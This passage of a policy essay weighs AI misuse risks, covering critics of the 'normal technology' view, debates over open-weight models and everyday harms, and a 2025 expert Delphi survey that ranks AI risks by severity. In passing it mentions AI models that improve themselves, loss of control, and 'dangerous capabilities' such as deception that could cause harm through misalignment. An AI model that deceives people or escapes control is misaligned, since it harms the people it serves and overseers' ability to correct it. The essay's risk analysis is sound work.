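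Rare and very large harms raise a more serious objection. Suppose a downstream defence stops 99% of attempts. If fraudsters try to steal $2,000 from each of 10,000 bank customers, the total loss is $200,000 instead of $20 million, and the bank can learn from the 100 frauds that succeeded. If 20 groups each try to start a pandemic, the same defence leaves an 18% chance that at least one succeeds, and the first success could kill millions. An unreliable safeguard in the AI model that deterred half of the groups would cut the chance to just under 10%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why such a safeguard may be worth having when a single failure would be disastrous.

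Other critics doubt that AI will stay normal. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the essay's view of the economy, but in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) he asks what happens if AI learns to improve itself. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that such self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and make arguments about AI's limits irrelevant. If that is right, defenders may not have time to adapt.

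Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They concede that an attacker, unlike a company, does not have to reorganise its work before using AI, so the slow spread of AI through the economy does not protect against misuse. They also expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. But they argue that restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months, and that governments should spend those months improving defences. They admit that this requires many agencies to legislate for, fund and coordinate the work, which the American federal government is not good at.

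That reply leaves room for a compromise. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also rejects nonproliferation and proposes using "adaptation buffers", the periods between the first demonstration of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, because controls become less practical as the number of developers grows. In hacking, the current buffer of a few months may be enough to repair important software, but a similar buffer in biology would be far too short for most countries to prepare for a new pandemic.

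### Everyday harms and open models

Another group of critics thinks that dramatic scenarios distract people from harm that AI already does. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training more powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written a well-known critique of large language models, replied that the harms from AI are "real and present". They wanted regulators to deal with the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. Some of this is misuse, so their complaint is partly that people worry about the wrong kinds of misuse.

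The best evidence against the distraction claim is in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risks made participants more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about present harms. The LessWrong explainer quotes a related argument from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who asks whether we should ignore future sea level rises because climate change is already causing droughts.

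The experiments measured worry, though, and companies' safety budgets and parliaments' time are more limited than people's capacity to worry. The evidence on how companies and lawmakers set priorities is mixed. Most companies' frontier safety frameworks set no threshold for discrimination, and New York's new law covers only disasters. But lawmakers in the United States, Britain and the European Union have all acted against fake sexual images, which are among the most common everyday abuses. So the critics' complaint fits companies' safety plans better than it fits legislation.

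Supporters of open models add that fear of misuse benefits large companies. The day before the 2023 Bletchley summit, Mozilla published a joint statement whose signatories included Yann LeCun, then at Meta. It called the idea that only tight, proprietary control of AI can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that licences and bans on open-weight models would reduce competition.

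A company can have a commercial interest in a warning that is also true, so the warning should still be judged on the evidence. The rules now in force also fit the accusation poorly. New York's main duties apply only to large developers, and neither New York's law nor California's bans open-weight models. Some companies that release such models, including Meta and Amazon, are themselves very large. The accusation would be stronger against a general ban on open weights, because that would remove cheap competitors whatever its intent.

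### What the experts judged most severe

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge how severe different AI risks could be. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

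The experts considered the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Each rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk. For the five years to 2030, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would add no further measures against AI risks, and then assuming that they would take "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

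| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no added measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Of the five categories, only "weapons and cyberattacks" is purely misuse. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI with abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or some other failure, so the two categories overlap. "False information" means errors that AI spreads inadvertently. The differences in average severity are too small to say which category is worst.

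The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if no further measures are taken, but Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophe broadly. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy or privacy. American government agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which makes a million deaths about 100 times as bad as a $100 billion loss.

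Ordinary crime could even reach that threshold if an expert counted losses over the full five years. At the 2025 rate, Americans would report to the FBI more than $100 billion in losses from all internet crime over five years. The losses that the FBI labels as AI-related would have to average about 22 times their 2025 level to reach $100 billion in that time.

Adding the percentages also does not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because one event, such as a major cyberattack, could count under several risks. The experts did not estimate that chance.

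There are good reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and each person rated the risks closest to their own work. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with strong forecasting records do. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though these were for disasters that would kill about 800 million people. In the biology trial described earlier, people surveyed beforehand expected AI to help novices far more than it measurably did.

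Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject such probabilities. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. That is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages. The comparison between risks is somewhat more useful because the panel judged them all on the same scale. But different members rated different risks, and an attack is easier to imagine reaching the top of the scale than a slow social change.

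### Where attention and severity differ

The survey doesn't support the view that misuse as a whole gets too much attention. When asked which three risks worried them most, 26.8% of the experts included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Disinformation and influence, another kind of misuse, came third with 22.1%. The emphasis on weapons and hacking in company safety frameworks therefore matches the experts' concerns. But there was no consensus, since nearly three-quarters of them left weapons and cyberattacks out of their top three.

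Within misuse, attention matches judged severity less closely. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up most of the misuse cases in the AI Incident Database but are not among the five risks judged most severe, so a count of incidents is a poor guide to the risks that experts fear most. Fraud still deserves attention because it harms many victims every year, whereas the worst attacks with AI-designed weapons remain hypothetical.

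The mismatch is clearest for competition and concentrated power. The experts judged both about as severe as weapons and cyberattacks, yet the company frameworks concentrate on weapons, hacking and loss of control. That is understandable, since a company can test whether its model helps with hacking but has no similar test for whether its industry is moving too fast. A company also has little reason to treat its own growing power as a danger. Saeri and colleagues argue that these problems call for competition policy, labour protections and other public rules, because safeguards in a model cannot solve them.

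The experts thought pragmatic measures could cut the chance that competition leads to catastrophe from 16.6% to 7%, a larger proportional reduction than for weapons and cyberattacks. If they are right, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's neglected category contains some of the risks that are easier to reduce. But the survey did not define the measures, so the experts may have imagined very different policies. It also had no questions about what any measure would cost or how well it would work, so it cannot show where extra effort would prevent the most harm.
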